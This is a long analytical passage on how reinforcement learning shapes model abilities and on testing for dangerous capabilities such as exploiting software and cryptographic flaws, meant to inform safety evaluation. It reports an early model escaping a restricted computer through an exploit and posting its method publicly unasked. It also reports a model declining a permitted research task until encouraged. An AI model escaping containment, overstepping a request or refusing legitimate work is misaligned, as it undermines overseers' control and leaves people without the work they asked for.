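| Model, tools, number of agents | Work with and without an expert's hints | The effect of the mathematician |

The base model would need a little fine-tuning on how to use the tools, with no mathematics in the training data, or it might fail for trivial reasons. The effects of reinforcement learning and the rest of the system may not be additive. For example, a base model might gain nothing from 60 agents because it can't coordinate them. Reinforcement learning would then matter mainly because it makes the rest of the system useful.

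For a result as difficult as the Riemann hypothesis, the base model would probably score zero in any practical number of attempts, which would leave the original question open. The laboratory could instead test one step at a time. It would find the decisive steps in a successful record of the work, restart the base model just before each one, and count how often it takes that step or an equivalent one. If there were ten decisive steps and the base model took each one once in 200 tries, it would complete the whole series about once in $10^{23}$ attempts, too rarely to measure directly. But a few thousand samples per step would be enough to estimate the separate rates.

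If the base model sometimes succeeded at each step, reinforcement learning would have combined existing skills into a reliable procedure. If it failed 100,000 times at a step that the trained model took easily, its success rate there would be below about one in 33,000 (at 95% confidence). That would be the best evidence yet of a new component skill. The test favours the base model in one respect, because the trained model wrote the text leading up to each step and may have left hints in it. It also puts the base model at a disadvantage by holding it to the trained model's route when it might have found a different one. Repeating the test on several independent proofs would reduce this second bias, and running it on copies of the model saved throughout training would show when each step became common.

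## What this means for dangerous capabilities nobody foresaw

Restarting a base model before each decisive step could show where an ability came from, but only after someone had noticed the ability. Safety testers, however, want to know in advance whether further training will give a model a dangerous ability it doesn't yet have. How much they can learn from the base model depends on whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities or composes them into new ones.

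### What each view implies for testing

If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, the base model already has every dangerous ability of the trained one at some low rate, and sampling it many times should reveal most of them. After about $3/p$ failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below $p$, so 3,000 failures rule out anything above one in a thousand. That many attempts are cheap for short answers but expensive for long tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a new Anthropic model to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, at a cost of just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. At $20 a run, the three million runs needed to rule out a success rate above one in a million would cost $60 million.

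The tester also has to know what to look for and how to recognise it. A program can detect when another program crashes, but nobody can safely follow instructions for a weapon to check whether they work. And a base model that has never learned to use tools may fail for reasons that a little fine-tuning would remove.

Even on the sharpening view, sampling the base model can miss a lot, because training changes the model between batches of rollouts. In the earlier example, a pair of rare steps became 500 times as common once training had reinforced the first step. A tester who samples only the base model has to catch both steps in the same sample.

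The test is even weaker if reinforcement learning can combine existing skills into new ones. In the string-function experiment, testing single functions would have revealed little about what training on pairs would add. Testing every combination is also impractical, because 20 skills form 1,140 sets of three, even ignoring order.

There are far fewer harmful outcomes than ways to reach them, so testers can check for the outcomes themselves and repeat the check as training goes on. Testing the base model is still useful, because in the controlled experiments training usually failed when a component skill was missing. If a dangerous task needs a skill that the base model lacks and that nothing in the planned training would teach, there is fair reason to worry less about that task.

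### From debugging to finding software flaws

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair ordinary software. Each task consists of a program, a report that it sometimes crashes, and tests that the repaired version must pass. To earn the reward, the model has to work out what the program assumes about its input, run the program on an input that breaks the assumption, and revise its guess if it doesn't crash. On a large project, the model also has to decide which files to read first and keep track of which ideas it has ruled out. These habits make passing the tests more likely, so an outcome reward strengthens them.

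Many security flaws are bugs that let an outsider deliberately break an assumption the programmer made. Looking for them requires the trained model to do most of the work of debugging, without the repair. Carlini and colleagues describe their model working in much this way, reading the code, guessing where a flaw might be, and running the program to check.

Suppose that finding a security flaw takes 12 correct decisions, and that the base model makes each one correctly 40% of the time. It will find the flaw about once in 60,000 attempts, so a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 2% chance of seeing it succeed. If reinforcement learning on debugging tasks raises the rate to 85% per decision, the model will find the flaw in 14% of attempts. None of the training rewards were for security work, and a reviewer who read every training task would have found nothing to object to.

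In this example, reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable at decisions it can already make. If the base model could make every decision when prompted but never went from one to the next by itself, a tester would see competent individual steps but no complete search. Training on the debugging tasks would then add composition, the ability to connect those steps.

The developer couldn't easily avoid this by removing tasks, because the shared steps make the model useful to programmers. But turning a flaw into a working attack takes further steps that bug-repair tasks don't reward, so debugging practice should improve a model's ability to find flaws more than its ability to exploit them. This fits Anthropic's description of its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, which the company said in March 2026 was much better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

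### Routes to surprise

A model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step can go from almost always failing a long task to routinely completing it, while its scores on short questions barely change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published with the models' release in June, reported that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Small gains per step would produce this pattern, but so would better planning or better recovery from mistakes.

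Some abilities also improve suddenly. In the robot-sorting game, a tester who examined the model towards the end of its long plateau would have had little reason to expect near-perfect scores soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A test of the finished model would still catch such a jump, but a test of an earlier copy could miss it, which puts staff at risk if they rely on that test when they start using a partly trained model.

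An ability can also come as a surprise because it arises as a by-product of rewards for something else, as in the debugging example. Testing more often doesn't help if nobody thinks to test for that ability. In the language experiment described earlier, a model began to reason in Chinese more often although no reward depended on the language, and the researchers noticed because they had set out to measure which language it used.

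### Reasons to expect some warning

Unlike biologists studying natural selection, developers can choose what gets rewarded. They write or buy the training tasks, so they can look for steps that those tasks share with dangerous ones. A developer with many thousands of varied tasks won't find every connection, but will have some basis for predicting which dangerous capabilities could emerge.

Rare behaviour can also be forecast from less rare behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to estimate from a small test what a model might do when millions of people use it. For each prompt they measured an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled response to the prompt shows the behaviour in question. Most prompts had tiny probabilities, but a few had much larger ones, and the larger ones followed a regular pattern. Let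 $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, approximately,

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test. In this made-up example, the tester measures the first two rows and uses them to predict the others:

| One prompt in | Chance of the behaviour per response | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Source |
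|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | 4.1 | Forecast |

$-\ln Q(n)$ falls by a third with each row. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably not bring out the behaviour, yet the tester could predict that among 100,000 prompts, one would bring it out fairly often.

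Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which gives false reassurance, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But some misses were large, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

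These forecasts assume that the model stays the same and that the new prompts resemble the old ones. Further training changes the model, so the method can't predict what reinforcement learning will add. But measuring a probability before it is large enough to see could still help. If a success rate climbed from one in a million to one in 10,000 over several saved copies of a model, a graph of the rate would look flat, while a graph of its logarithm would show a steady rise.

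A tester can use a model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to produce a short, fixed piece of text, without sampling. The probability of success on a long task with tools is harder to calculate, because the model can succeed in countless ways and no single text represents them all.

Later work has extrapolated across successive models. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested how much simulated money models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total doubled about every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months from that model onwards. Six months of growth multiplies the total by about 44 at the first rate and about 380 at the second, so a forecast based on the old trend would have correctly predicted an increase but put the total nearly nine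 times too low.

The figures rest on only 12 contracts, and a few large ones can dominate the total. The best model broke into all 12, so its score has little room to rise even if the model becomes more capable. The trend also combines every change between one model and the next, so it can't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected partners, largely because of what it could do with software flaws. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to write working programs that exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

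Anthropic writes that it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which it calls "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It says the improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. On this account, the abilities were a by-product of training aimed at other skills.

This doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pre-training but gives no breakdown. The company attributes the model's unusually large general improvement to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. Those advances might concern pre-training, reinforcement learning or both. Even if the ability was "not explicitly trained", the training may have included an unknown amount of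 ordinary security writing and bug-fixing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether post-training built the ability from simpler skills, improved an existing ability, or left unchanged what a better base model could already do.

The ability was not a complete surprise either. Britain's AI Security Institute had tracked models' performance on security tasks since 2023, and described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. The institute says that two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics have pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. If two companies reached similar levels at about the same time, general progress in coding is a more likely cause than something peculiar to one company's training.

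Opus 4.6's two successes deserve more attention than its near-zero success rate suggests. If it made 300 attempts, a user making 100 would have had about an even chance of at least one success. By the standard of practical support, the older model already had the ability on at least some of these flaws. A tester who treated the two successes as a starting point for further testing would have been better prepared for the next model than one who rounded them down to zero.

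The number 181 may also overstate how broad the change was. In Anthropic's formal version of the Firefox test, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models when the testers removed those bugs, and across both versions it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, improved when the testers removed the two easiest targets. Anthropic guesses that it had identified them as promising and wasted its attempts on them. A low score can therefore reflect a bad choice of target as well as a lack of skill.

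### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic designs. One was HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. After about 60 hours, the model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model made the best known attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result threatened any system in use. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

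The model at first declined to work on AES, writing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. A researcher then told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. After a few more messages of encouragement, none of which contained any cryptography, it found the central idea within about three days. The effort cost roughly $100,000, so a standard test with a small budget would have missed the ability even with the right prompt.

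Anthropic had announced the model behind these results more than three months earlier. Later versions of the model may explain some of the delay, but much of the ability was probably there when the company assessed the model for release. If so, a persistent user with a large budget was enough to produce this surprise without further reinforcement learning.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

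The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They disclosed nothing about how they trained the models, so the role of reinforcement learning is unknown here too. It is also unclear how much the models contributed, because the statement doesn't describe how much the researchers did.

The case is better evidence about testing. Both companies had looked for this kind of ability before release, and Anthropic had asked in July how researchers should respond if a model broke a system in real use. The companies could look for the ability without knowing how training produces it, but they had to think of it first, which was easier after the results on HAWK and AES.

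### When developers run their tests

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, during training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge on several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. The snapshots included a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide an ability. In its final judgement, Anthropic considered the versions it might release and trends during training.

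Tests that involve people take longer, so Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of the model for its trials of how much the model helps participants with dangerous biology, and for probing by outside experts. It relied on the automated scores to confirm that the finished model was similar. That is reasonable if abilities change gradually. But if the model had learned to combine its knowledge in a new way between the two versions, automated tests of each piece separately might not have shown it.

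A model can pose risks before its public release. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review approved the model, and internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. Early versions then did several things that alarmed the company. In one case, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a restricted computer, and it used a multi-step exploit to get broad internet access. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which the user had not asked it to do.

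Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions. Automated checks during training had struggled to simulate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. Some of the problem came from the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but the gap in testing is the one you would expect from the arithmetic of long tasks, and running the same short tests more often would not have closed it.

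Later documents follow a similar schedule. The August risk report includes a section on reviews before internal deployment, and Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests run before public release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided before a broad release that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers.

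An assessment can also go out of date after launch. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint about a month after Mythos Preview was announced. In three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Ten failures by an earlier checkpoint would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, so the underlying change may have been modest. But a developer who tests only the launch version would miss the change, whatever its size.

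Testing during reinforcement learning would close some of these gaps, and most of the tests could be automatic. Human trials are too slow to repeat for every snapshot, but a developer could start a new one whenever scores on the automatic tests changed by more than a set amount. The automatic tests would have to include some long tasks and some that combine skills, or they would trigger the human trials too late.

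### Measuring progress before the first success

Milestone scoring records how far each attempt got, whereas an all-or-nothing test gives no information until the model first succeeds. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, a benchmark from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides building an exploit into 16 abilities in five tiers, and programs check each ability.

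All the models tested could trigger the flaws, which is the lowest tier. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards controlling memory inside the engine's protective barrier, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier. It achieved full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one did twice when run with its developer's private software. A test of full control alone would have scored every earlier model at zero, but the milestones show that Opus 4.6 got one stage further than its predecessors.

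This benchmark appeared after Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure it. The milestones also didn't indicate how long the next stage would take. Cheng and colleagues call the barrier a "capability cliff", and a model's progress up to a cliff doesn't show whether the next model will get past it. A series of milestones assumes a particular route, so a model that took a different one could succeed while scoring badly on the intermediate stages.

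Milestones that let testers track a dangerous ability as it develops could also help a model learn that ability if they ended up as rewards in training. They would give the model partial credit, which often makes an otherwise unreachable ability learnable, as it did in the robot-sorting game. Developers therefore have good reason to keep such tests separate from their training tasks.

Tracking the reliability of single steps gives earlier warning for long tasks. The tester starts the model at many points within a task and records how often it takes a good next step. For a task of 60 steps with independent errors, the results might look like this as training goes on:

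| Snapshot | Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 94% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 3 | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| 4 | 99% | 55% | Over 99% |

A tester who makes ten full attempts at each snapshot will probably see no successes from the first two and a success from the third. Testing about a thousand single steps per snapshot would be enough to detect the rise from 90% to 94%. Each success from the first snapshot would take over 500 full attempts, or up to 33,000 steps.

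Small errors in measuring the reliability of each step compound over a long task. If the true reliability is between 88% and 92%, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.7%. Mistakes also tend to come in clusters, and testing steps separately can't show whether the model would connect them by itself. Step tracking therefore works well for the first kind of surprise but poorly for composition.

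A more direct test for composition is to briefly train a copy of each snapshot on the dangerous task. If one snapshot needs 500 training steps to acquire the ability and a later one needs 50, the later model has moved closer to it, even if both score zero before this training. Jones and colleagues warn that searching for a behaviour like this can turn up things that would never happen in normal use, and can miss others if the search goes wrong. A copy that learns the task also has the ability the developer is worried about, so it needs at least as much protection as the original.
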